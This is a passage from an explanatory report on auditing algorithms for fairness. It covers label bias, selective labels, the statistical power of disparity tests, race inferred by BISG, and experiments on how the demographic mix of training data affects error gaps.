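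Base rates can also change, because people may adjust their behaviour to the consequences of being flagged. Penn and Patty (2026) consider this case in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*. An agency could equalise its tool's error rates by randomly altering some results, then set a different fine for each group so that both groups obey the rules equally often. Error rates and PPVs would then match across the groups, but two people with the same result could pay different fines because of their group. Few agencies could defend this policy openly, and in many countries it would probably be illegal.

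### When the target label is biased

The proofs assume that the recorded outcome is the true one. If it isn't, a tool can do serious harm even when an audit finds no disparity on any error measure.

Suppose an auditor tests a new hiring model on the records of 100 male and 100 female supervisors. Half of each group did the job well. Managers gave good ratings to all 50 of the men who did well but only 30 of the 50 women, and poor ratings to everyone else. The model has learnt to predict these ratings, and it mispredicts them equally often for men and women.

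| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Did the job well | 50 | 50 |
| Received a good rating | 50 | 30 |
| Model selects, out of those with a good rating | 45 | 27 |
| Model selects, out of those with a poor rating | 5 | 7 |
| Accuracy, measured against ratings | 90% | 90% |
| False negative rate, measured against ratings | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate, measured against ratings | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate, measured against actual work | 10% | 42% |

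The last row assumes that the model selects two of the 20 good women with poor ratings, the same 10% rate as for other women with poor ratings. It then selects 29 of the 50 good women and misses 21. Because the auditor sees only the ratings, the auditor would report equal accuracy and equal error rates. To find the problem, the auditor needs a second measure of good work that does not depend on the managers, such as the number of late shipments on each supervisor's shifts.

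COMPAS has a similar weakness, because ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by arrests. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people recorded as law-abiding may therefore have reoffended, and if police catch offenders from one group more often, every error rate in the dispute could be misleading. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this label bias and see no easy solution. They say developers often predict arrests for violent crimes instead of minor offences, because police are thought to record violence more evenly. This reduces the bias but narrows what is predicted. An algorithm that predicts patients' health care costs instead of their needs has the same flaw.

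### Outcomes nobody can observe

Even an accurate label may exist for only some people. Corbett-Davies and Goel define the outcome in bail decisions as whether a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, which nobody can observe for defendants who stay in jail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision an auditor wants to check also determines whose outcomes the auditor can see.

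The invented company has invited 140 women and can see how well they do if it hires them all. It doesn't know how the 260 it rejected would have done. If 52 of those would have done well, the false negative rate is 31.7%. If 130 would have, it is 53.7%. The company's records would be identical in both cases, including the reassuring false discovery rate of 20%. A model retrained on these records would also learn only from people the old model selected.

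ProPublica could estimate both error rates because the defendants in its data spent an average of 623 days out of custody, long enough for many new arrests to be recorded. Rejected job applicants leave no comparable record, so unless the company has given some of them a work trial, an auditor must rely on assumptions about how they would have performed.

### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

Selection rates avoid both problems, but they are hard to interpret. The company's rates of 50% and 35% could arise because women had fewer chances to gain experience, managers marked them down, recruiters set a higher cutoff for women, or the company's advertisements attracted fewer experienced women. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but any of them could produce the same impact ratio of 0.70.

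Error rates are similarly ambiguous. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a group can have a higher false positive rate because the decision-maker flags its members at a lower level of risk, which would be discriminatory, or because more of its members are at high risk. Unequal standards affect the people close to the cutoff, but error rates average over everyone on one side of it, a problem economists call infra-marginality.

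Auditors often respond by adjusting, which means comparing people who are alike in other respects. Suppose the hiring auditor compares applicants with and without career breaks.

| | Men invited | Women invited |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 288 of 480 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Career break | 12 of 120 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Everyone | 300 of 600 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |

The disparity between men and women disappears once the auditor adjusts for career breaks. This explains the disparity if people with career breaks do the job worse. But if they do it just as well, the tool is excluding women through an irrelevant requirement, and the adjustment hides this. The adjusted results are the same in both cases, so the auditor also needs evidence on whether career breaks predict poor work.

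Adjusting for job-related features can also uncover a disparity. If the women who apply are more experienced than the men, a tool could invite both at equal rates while ranking each woman below equally experienced men. Ferrara proposes a test for such cases. It removes whatever the job-related features explain from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then checks whether the remainders are associated. Someone must first decide which features count as job-related, and the test cannot check that decision.

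Chouldechova found that, among people in the COMPAS data who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72. The lower figure is the fairer summary only if the record of prior offences reflects what people did. If the record partly reflects where police patrolled, the adjustment removes from the estimate some of the unfairness the audit was meant to find.

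### The case for each measure, and against all of them

Anyone who builds or audits a tool must still choose a measure, as Amsterdam did for its welfare screening model. One measure, equal selection rates, cannot be distorted by biased ratings or missing outcomes. Chouldechova thinks it suits employment and admissions, where the law or an institution's aims may call for selecting similar proportions of each group, but sees little reason to require it when predicting crime.

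The argument for equal error rates is based on the harm to people who are misclassified. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica asked readers to consider defendants wrongly classified as future criminals. In Chouldechova's analysis, if being flagged added a year to a defendant's sentence, then among defendants who would not reoffend, black defendants would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants.

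Calibration matters most to the people who use the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that without it, a judge would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), an expanded version of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues reject fairness measures such as equal selection rates and equal false positive rates as targets. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes if these help, and apply one cutoff to everyone. Their main example is diabetes screening, which is worthwhile for people whose risk is at least 1.5%. That cutoff would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Screening 75% of each group would require cutoffs of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Asian Americans with a risk between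 1.5% and 2.2% would then miss a useful test, and white Americans with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would take a needless one. The researchers also prove that, for almost all possible distributions of risk, the most beneficial policy has neither equal selection rates nor equal false positive rates.

False positive rates can also improve for bad reasons. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start pursuing minor drug offences among black residents. If this added 1,000 people to ProPublica's data, all correctly scored as low risk, the false positive rate for black defendants would fall from 45% to 29%, although nobody would be better off. In another exercise with the Broward County data, they equalised false positive rates by making the risk estimates for black defendants less precise, until these were barely better than guesswork.

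Calibration also gives little protection against discrimination. A bank that wanted to avoid lending to black applicants could score people only by postcode. If black and white residents of each postcode defaulted at the same rate, the scores would be calibrated by race, but the bank would still refuse creditworthy people who live in poor areas. Scores calibrated by one attribute may also be miscalibrated by another. COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race, but women with a score of 7 reoffend about 55% of the time and men about 65%, so a single cutoff holds women to a stricter standard.

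These are strong reasons against forcing a tool to meet a parity target, but the proposed alternative, one cutoff for everyone, depends on conditions that hiring rarely meets. Patients and doctors want the same thing from a diabetes test, and the number of tests isn't fixed. In hiring, interviews are limited, and the employer that picks the cutoff bears little of the harm when it rejects a suitable applicant. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that people may disagree about priorities when places are scarce. A single cutoff is also only as fair as the risk estimates behind it. If these predict the ratings of managers who marked women down, the company will turn away suitable women even though it applies the same cutoff to every applicant.

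## Statistical limits: small groups and unrecorded race

Chance affects every measure in an audit. A tool that treats women and men alike will still invite slightly different shares of them in most months, just as two fair coins rarely give the same number of heads in 100 tosses each. An auditor therefore has to work out whether chance alone could explain a gap, which depends on how many people are in each group. The auditor also has to know who belongs to which group, and many organisations do not record people's race.

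### How many people a test needs

Two numbers describe how reliable a test is. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the groups' true rates are equal, and auditors usually choose 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a true gap of a given size, and 80% is a common target. If the true selection rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

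where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, an impact ratio of 0.8. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 384 people per group. If the tool selects 5% of men and 4% of women, the ratio is still 0.8, but the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0859 / 0.0001, or 6,735 people per group. The formula divides by the square of the gap, which falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, while the part in square brackets, which measures random variation, falls only to about a sixth. Other standard formulas give slightly different answers, so an auditor should plan for about 390 people per group at the higher rates and 6,750 at the lower ones.

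*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring bias by the number of people a test needs to detect a gap in error rates. The more people the test needs, the less biased the system is by this measure. This has some logic when applied to selection rates. If 50% of men and 40% of women get an interview, then among 10,000 women, 1,000 fewer get one than would at the men's rate. If the rates are 5% and 4%, only 100 fewer do. But in both cases a woman is four-fifths as likely as a man to get an interview, and a disparity that is hard to detect may still matter a great deal to her.

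If a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the difference would not be statistically significant. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 16% of audits (the p-value). The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 4 percentage points in women's favour to 24 in men's. An audit of this size would detect a true gap of 10 points only about 29% of the time, so it would usually miss a true impact ratio of 0.8.

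An auditor who cannot add more people to the sample can still calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that the test would detect 80% of the time. For two groups of n people each, with selection rates near p, this gap is about 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n). The table shows it for selection rates around 45%.

| People in each group | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 40 | 31 percentage points |
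| 100 | 20 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 1,600 | 5 points |

Comparing error rates takes even more people, because each rate is calculated from only some members of a group. A false negative rate, for example, depends only on the suitable applicants. In the invented hiring tool, 41% of women were suitable. If the same share of the 40 women aged 46 to 55 were suitable, their false negative rate would be based on about 16 people.

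Small groups also weaken tests of how well a model ranks people. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) simulated audits of models that make predictions about students. Accuracy here means the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen student who has the predicted outcome above a randomly chosen student who does not. With 500 students in each of two groups, an audit had an 80% chance of detecting a gap in accuracy between the groups only if the gap was at least 0.1, such as 0.85 versus 0.75. For gaps of 0.05 or less, even 2,000 students in total were far too few to reach that chance. The chance of detection fell further when one group made up 90% of the students.

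### Intersectional groups and false alarms

Each additional attribute divides the same people into more groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups, so 1,000 applicants average 25 per group. Some groups will be much smaller. If 40% of the applicants are women, 10% belong to a particular minority and 20% are aged 46 to 55, and these attributes are unrelated, only eight applicants are women from that minority in that age band.

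Even if the tool treated all 40 groups alike, testing each group at the 5% level would also produce two false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one would be 87% if the tests were independent. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a group's p-value must be below 0.125% to be flagged. But this raises the number of people needed to detect the gap between 50% and 40% from about 390 to about 810 per group.

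A milder correction, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the auditor reports. The auditor sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.125%, the next with 0.25% and so on up to 5%, and reports every gap up to the last one that passes. An auditor who repeats the tests every month needs a further correction.

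*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that adapts to the size of the group, which an auditor can use instead of a fixed threshold such as the four-fifths rule. The test compares a group's selection rate with everyone else's. If the tool selected at least 30 people and rejected at least 30, both inside and outside the group, the test uses a standard formula for large samples. Otherwise, it draws many possible pairs of selection rates that fit the observed counts and calculates the gap for each pair. It then reports a disparity if the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero.

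Ferrara and colleagues also calculated the smallest group that can still yield a finding, which depends on how often the tool rejects people overall.

| Share of all people the tool rejects | Rejections needed to show that a group is at a disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 out of 10 |
| 40% | 8 out of 10 |
| 50% | 9 out of 10 |
| 90% | 35 out of 35 |

Probability explains the last row. If a tool rejects 90% of everyone, the chance that it rejects all 35 members of a group through luck alone is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. That is just low enough for the test to flag a disparity, because a 5% test allows 2.5% for false alarms in each direction. For 34 people the chance is 2.8%, which is too high. An employer that rejects 90% of applicants could therefore reject all 34 members of a group without this test flagging a disparity.

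The invented hiring tool rejected 36 of the 40 women aged 46 to 55 (90%) but only 56% of all applicants, a gap that would count as a finding. If it had invited 14 of these women instead of four, their selection rate would have been 35%, against 45% for everyone else. The ratio of the two rates would still have been below 0.8, but the difference would not have been statistically significant.

Ferrara and colleagues tried their test on the COMPAS data and on US census data about income, splitting each dataset at random 20 times. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the gap exceeded a fixed threshold of 10 percentage points in about half of the splits, but their test found no disparity in any split. In a large group in the census data, the test detected a gap smaller than that threshold. Ferrara and colleagues warn that auditors can still hide a real disparity by reporting only the measures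 that look good, and urge auditors to publish every measure they tested.

### What a null result can show

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, examined an audit procedure using simulated patients so that they could build in the disparities themselves. For each of 16 medical conditions or outcomes, they generated 12,000 patients and trained models to predict that condition or outcome. They looked for the largest gap in true positive or false positive rates between groups defined by 15 attributes and three combinations of attributes.

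The largest gaps were supported by the least evidence. Groups defined by both race and insurance differed by 70 percentage points on average, more than groups defined by any single attribute. But the smallest of these groups contained an average of only three patients with the condition. The minimum detectable effect was therefore 102 points, while the largest possible gap is 100. Roy and colleagues had planned significance tests only for single attributes, so they did not present the gaps between these combined groups as findings.

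Larger gaps also did not always have stronger evidence among single attributes. The gap by race averaged 27 points and was significant for 11 of the 16 conditions. The gap by food security averaged only 19 points but was significant for all 16, because the smaller group contained about 123 patients with the condition, compared with nine in the smallest racial group. The gap by age averaged 11 points and was never significant, but the minimum detectable effect was 33 points, so this result is not evidence that the models treated age groups alike. Minimum detectable effects are only rough guides here because they depend on the smallest group alone, and several attributes had gaps below their minimum that were still significant for every condition.

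Auditors who find no significant disparity should therefore also report the smallest gap they could reliably have detected. In the audit of 100 men and 100 women, for example, they should report that they would often have missed gaps of less than 20 percentage points.

Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, took this approach when they audited their own company's product, which uses language models to recommend whether a US health insurer should approve a treatment or send the request for further human review. They counted a recommendation as an error if it differed from a nurse's decision, and decided in advance that the smallest gap that would matter was 5 percentage points. They concluded there was no meaningful disparity only if the confidence interval for the gap stayed within 5 points in either direction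 and the test had at least 80% power.

The comparison by sex met these conditions. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to 0.7 points. For race, the gap was almost as small, with error rates of 6.7% for non-white and 7.3% for white patients, but the test's power was only 51%. When Selvaraj and colleagues adjusted for the medical guideline involved and one other characteristic at a time, the interval extended beyond 5 points. They called the result for race inconclusive.

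Their 5-point limit is generous, because when error rates are around 6%, one group's rate could be almost twice another's without exceeding the limit. Their caution about race was still justified, because only 920 of their 7,166 cases had a usable record of it.

### Why race is often missing

US lenders often lack data on race because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars them from asking applicants about it. Mortgages are an exception, because another law requires lenders to record race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that lenders may also invite applicants to volunteer the information for compliance checks. The ban makes it harder for a loan officer to discriminate deliberately, but it also makes it harder to find out whether a lender's model disadvantages one group.

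Data that lenders and employers buy can also lack information on race. Credit bureau records, for example, do not include it. According to the Urban Institute's *Ethics and Empathy in Using Imputation to Disaggregate Data for Racial Equity* (2021), this has hindered challenges to the use of credit checks in hiring.

Privacy is another obstacle. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* notes that collecting sensitive attributes such as race can conflict with privacy law and with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. People may also refuse to give this information because they worry about how a company would use it.

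### Inferring race from surname and address

When race is missing, auditors often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, adopted this method to check lenders for discrimination. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the procedure, which has four main steps:

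1. Find the person's surname on a census list of 151,671 surnames, and look up what share of people with that name belong to each racial or ethnic group.
2. Find the small census area that contains the person's address, and look up what share of each group's adults nationwide live there.
3. For each group, multiply the two shares.
4. Divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

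For example, 73% of people named Smith are white. Suppose, for simplicity, that the other 27% are all black, and that an applicant named Smith lives in an area that is home to 2 of every million white adults in the country and 20 of every million black adults. Multiplying the surname percentages by the area figures gives 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 for white and 0.27 × 20 = 5.4 for black. The probability that the applicant is black is 5.4 / (1.46 + 5.4), or 79%, compared with 27% from the surname alone.

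The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications that included the applicant's race. When one black applicant and one applicant who was not black were picked at random, BISG gave the black applicant the higher probability of being black 95% of the time. But for Native Americans, the estimates had almost no relation to recorded identity (a correlation of 0.06), so an audit based on BISG could show very little about how a lender treats them. The CFPB had also excluded 12% of the original applications, nearly all because the surname was not on BISG's surname list. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, add that the census often undercounts minorities and that the list omits many of their less common surnames.

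BISG also assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often false, because relatives who share a surname may live near each other. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes an improvement by Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman, who use voter files to count how often each surname occurs in each place.

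### How errors in inferred race distort a disparity

Even if BISG is right about most people, the measured disparity can be wrong, because BISG's errors may be related to the outcome. Chen and colleagues give an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. An auditor who knows only the addresses and assigns everyone to the more likely group would count the whole rich neighbourhood as A and the whole poor one as B, and would measure a gap of 100 percentage points instead of 40.

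Chen and colleagues propose counting people fractionally, so that each resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 70% A and 30% B. In their example, this gives the correct gap, but only because the lender approves A and B at the same rate within each neighbourhood. The result would be wrong if the lender instead approved 80% of A and 60% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 40% of A and 20% of B in the poor one.

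| | Lender treats neighbours alike | Lender favours A in each neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 40 points | 36 points |
| Gap when the auditor assigns people to the likelier group | 100 points | 48 points |
| Gap when the auditor counts people fractionally | 40 points | 19 points |

Fractional counting gives A and B the same approval rate within each neighbourhood, so it misses any unequal treatment of neighbours. Chen and colleagues confirmed on real mortgage data that assigning people to the likelier group usually exaggerated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on how sure the auditor had to be before assigning someone. The CFPB used the probabilities directly to support a $98 million fine against a car lender. Critics objected that BISG overstates disparities.

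Kallus, Mao and Zhou prove a more general limit in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). Proxies alone usually give only a range that must contain the disparity, not its exact size. In the example of the lender that favours A, the auditor would see 74 approvals in the rich neighbourhood and 26 in the poor one. Group B could have received as few as four of these 100 approvals, if the lender approved all 70 members of A in the rich neighbourhood and only members of A in the poor one, or as many as 56. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 92 points in favour of A to 12 points in favour of B. Auditors can calculate similar bounds when some applicants leave a question about race blank.

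Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that inferred race can inflate one group's disparity and shrink another's in the same data. They matched the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race, with average car insurance premiums by postcode, age and sex. They then compared the results using self-reported race with the results using race inferred by a version of BISG that also uses first names.

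| Extra monthly premium compared with white voters | Self-reported race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic voters | $3.55 | $3.32 |
| Asian voters | $2.04 | $1.77 |

Of the people the method labelled black, 22% had described themselves as white, which moved the group's average towards that of white voters. This alone would have reduced the gap for black voters to $1.71. But the method is also more likely to label people black if they live in heavily black areas, where premiums tend to be higher, and this more than reversed the reduction. After adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for black voters was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

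The premiums were averages for a standard driver, so race could affect them only through postcode, age and sex. Errors related to location are therefore especially important in this study. The distortion could be smaller, or be reversed, if individual decisions varied more within an area. The results still matter for insurance regulators because, as Xin and colleagues report, Colorado's draft testing rules and New York's guidance both allow for inferred race.

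### Getting better information on race

McCartan and Fisher's method, BIRDiE, corrects the estimates by assuming that surname has no effect on the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and are alike in other recorded respects. It reduced errors in estimates of racial differences in party registration in North Carolina by up to 84%. The assumption is less safe in hiring, where a recruiter may react to the surname itself.

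Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues instead collect a sample of people whose race and outcome are both known, and use it to adjust the census figures for the setting being studied. The adjustment improved disparity estimates for home loans and voters. A lender that is not allowed to ask about race would first need another legal source for such a sample.

Asking people their race avoids the errors of inferring it, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Xin and colleagues also discuss a proposal from the UK government's work on access to demographic data, in which a trusted third party holds the data and runs the comparison without telling the insurer anyone's race. The third party could also pool records from several companies that use the same model, which would make the smallest groups larger.

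## Training experiments: what more diverse data changes

Small groups cause problems for models as well as for auditors. The EU's AI Act includes a duty to examine training data for bias, and one possible remedy for underrepresentation is to add records from the groups that have too few. How much this helps depends on why the model makes mistakes.

### Variance, model bias and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error rate into three parts. Suppose the company trains its tool 100 times, each time on a different random sample of past supervisors, then runs all 100 models on one applicant, a woman with ten years' experience and a career break.

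Variance measures how often a single model disagrees with the majority of models trained on different samples of records. If 80 of 100 models accept an applicant and 20 reject her, the decision depends partly on which records the company happened to draw.

Model bias is the error that remains when models trained on different samples vote on a prediction, and the majority's answer is compared with the best prediction anyone could make from the recorded features. It arises when a model is too simple for the pattern it has to learn. For example, a model that subtracts the same number of points for every year out of work cannot learn that the first year matters and later ones don't. This hurts women more if they take longer breaks than men.

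Noise is the error that remains even in the best prediction. If 70% of women with the same record would do the job well, the best prediction is that each of them would, and it is wrong for 30% of them.

In this example, most of the models make the best prediction, so there is no model bias. A perfectly stable model would misjudge 30% of such women. The 20 models that reject her raise the average error to 38% (80% × 30% + 20% × 70%). More records would make the models agree more often and could remove the extra 8 percentage points. A more flexible model reduces model bias, but it often needs more records because it can also fit patterns that arose by chance. Only better measurements reduce noise. For example, the company could ask applicants what they did during a career break, which might help it identify the 30% whom a stable model would misjudge.

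The gap in error rates between two groups is then

**gap = |(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|**

where N, B and V are the average noise, model bias and variance in each group. For yes-or-no predictions, Chen and colleagues weight the terms, because a model that departs from a mistaken majority is right. They also prove that if noise differs between the groups, no model can close the gap without new information, unless its predictions are worse than the best possible ones. A developer can estimate variance by retraining a model on resampled records, but separating model bias from noise is much harder.

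### How far more records can narrow a gap

A learning curve shows how a group's error falls as its number of training records, n, grows. Chen and colleagues use the formula

**error = αn^(−β) + δ**

where α sets the size of the error that more records can remove, β sets how fast it falls, and δ is the floor that remains with unlimited records. The floor consists of noise and any model bias that more records don't remove. In the invented example below, α is 1 and β is 0.5 for both sexes, and the floors are 5% for men and 9% for women.

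| Men's records | Women's records | Men's error | Women's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 6% | 11.5% | 5.5 points |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 6% | 10% | 4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 5.1% | 9.1% | 4 points |

Raising the number of women's records from 400 to 10,000 halves the gap, from 8 points to 4. The first 1,200 extra records remove 2.5 points, and the next 8,400 remove only 1.5. Once the groups are equally large, adding the same number of records to both leaves the gap at 4 points, the difference between their error floors. If the company added only women's records, the gap could shrink further, but not below 3 points, because men's error would still be 6% and women's could not fall below 9%.

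Chen and colleagues fitted curves of error against training set size to real data, including census records used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their model missed 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people had cut this gap in false negative rates by 40%. They estimated from the curves that about 4 points of it would remain with unlimited data, and that the gap in false positive rates would stay at about 8 points.

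Part of the remaining gap seemed to come from poor measurement. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. The difference was much smaller in other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay. If so, using more detailed job categories could reduce the gap among managers, even if adding more people to the data would not.

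They reached a different conclusion about a model that predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. Its errors were larger for books by women, but the curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented sex could eliminate the gap.

Group size alone is also a poor guide to accuracy. In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Hispanic patients made up 3.4% of the data and white patients 71%, but predictions for Hispanic patients had the lowest error of the five ethnic groups.

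These forecasts assume that new records come from the same population as the old ones and that the labels are sound. The formula also assumes that each group's error depends only on that group's records, but a model can use one group's records to improve its predictions for another. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, both groups' error rates rose.

### Changing only the mix of people

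Adding women's records increases both their number and their share of the data. To separate these effects, several teams trained models on datasets of equal size with different mixes of people.

The 2018 Gender Shades audit drew attention to lower accuracy on women in commercial face analysis. Researchers have often blamed a similar gap in face recognition on a shortage of women's photos in the training data. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) tested this explanation by training 42 models, one for each combination of two photo collections, three training methods and seven mixes of men and women. They set each model's threshold so that it wrongly matched only one in 100,000 pairs of photos of different people, then measured how many pairs of photos of the same person it recognised.

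For each combination of collection and method, Albiero and colleagues trained one model on the largest possible balanced set. They then compared each model's accuracy for men and women on four groups of test photos. The models were more accurate for men in 22 of the 24 comparisons.

The table shows the results of changing only the mix of the training set while keeping its size fixed. It covers the most accurate combination of collection and method, tested on photos of white people.

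| Women's share of the training photos | Men recognised | Women recognised | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | −6.80 points |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 1.02 points |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 1.79 points |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 2.70 points |
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 4.56 points |

With this combination, the gap was smallest in all four test groups when women made up 75% of the training data. Albiero and colleagues write in their abstract that a male majority minimises the gap, but their tables and conclusion do not support this. They trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

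Women also benefited from men's photos. Training only on women gave the best results for women in just six of 24 comparisons, whereas training only on men gave the best results for men in 20. In one case, a model trained only on women recognised 63% of pairs of African American women, while one whose training data was 25% men recognised 78%. Building a separate model for each sex could therefore make results worse for women.

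Balance helped more in a study of deepfake detection. In *Fair Talking-Bench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to distinguish real videos of people talking from AI-generated ones. In each comparison, the balanced and unbalanced training sets contained the same number of videos. They tested the detectors on a balanced set and measured the largest gap between groups in the share of real or fake videos classified correctly.

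| Detector | 4,743 videos: unbalanced | 4,743 videos: balanced | 2,208 videos: unbalanced | 2,208 videos: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 29 points | 22 points | 39 points | 25 points |
| FTCN | 49 points | 31 points | 35 points | 14 points |
| TALL | 22 points | 11 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Adapter | 6 points | 6 points | 27 points | 19 points |

Balancing the training data reduced the gap in seven of the eight comparisons and hardly changed it in the other. It also helped the detectors catch more fakes at a very low false-alarm rate. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because the test set contained only 291 real videos, or about 36 for each combination of sex and race, so one misjudged real video moved a group's rate by almost 3 percentage points. But balancing did not change the gap in overall accuracy for Xception with the larger training set, and it slightly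 increased that gap for FTCN.

Adapter builds on CLIP, a vision-language model that had already learnt from images and text before Wu and colleagues trained the detector. That earlier training may explain why Adapter's gaps were small with the larger training set. But with the smaller set, its gaps were large and depended on the mix of people, so the composition of the new data still mattered.

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, found that the effect of more diverse training data can differ between two attributes in the same task. They trained models to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using seven mixes of patients ranging from only men to only women. Models trained mostly on men ranked men's lesions more accurately than women's. With balanced or mostly female data, the standard model worked about equally well for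 both sexes.

Age followed a different pattern. The models were most accurate for patients aged 50 or under and generally became less accurate with age, whether the training data favoured younger people, older people or covered all age groups equally. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and uneven pigment on older skin hide the signs of cancer. The learning curve for older patients may therefore level off at a higher error rate, so a better imaging method could help them more than a larger share of the training images. The evidence is weaker than for sex, because the training set that favoured older patients was only half the size of the one that favoured younger patients. The researchers also did no significance tests.

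They also tried training the model to predict the patient's sex alongside the diagnosis and, separately, penalising it for retaining information that revealed the patient's sex. Neither change did much to narrow the gap when the training data were mostly male.

The mix of groups in a dataset may matter less when the dataset is larger. Raumanns and colleagues contrast their results with a study by Sies and others, who found no significant sex difference in a commercial skin cancer program trained on more than 150,000 images, although its training data included more men than women. With so many images, even the smaller group may be large enough for its variance to be low.

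### When a smaller gap leaves people worse off

A gap can shrink because the group with better results loses accuracy. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a model that finds faces in photos. They trained it on photo sets of equal size, leaving out one group at a time, and averaged the results of three runs.

| Training photos | Women's faces found | Men's faces found | Gap |
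|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 76.0% | 73.0% | 3.0 points |
| No women | 74.5% | 73.1% | 1.4 points |
| No men | 78.8% | 71.1% | 7.7 points |

Removing women from the training photos roughly halved the gap in face detection between women and men, but mainly because the model found fewer women's faces. It found hardly any additional men's faces. An auditor who looked only at the gap would prefer this model.

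The effect of leaving an ethnic group out of the training data varied by group. When Moussi and colleagues left out Asian faces, the model still found 92% of Asian faces, a higher share than for any other group. When they left out black faces, it found 83.5% of black faces, compared with about 86% when they left out Asian or Indian faces. Every version of the model found a smaller share of black faces than of any other group's. A single annotator judged each person's sex and ethnicity from the photos, so some labels may be wrong.

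Developers can cause a similar loss by deleting data to balance a dataset. Albiero and colleagues removed about half of the men's photos from their better collection. With the most accurate training method, this reduced accuracy for both sexes in three of the four test groups. In the hardest test, recognition fell from 52% to 40% for men and from 26% to 22% for women. The gap narrowed by 9 points because recognition fell more for men than for women. Developers should report not only the gap but also each group's error rate before and after a change in the data.

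### Adding data from other hospitals

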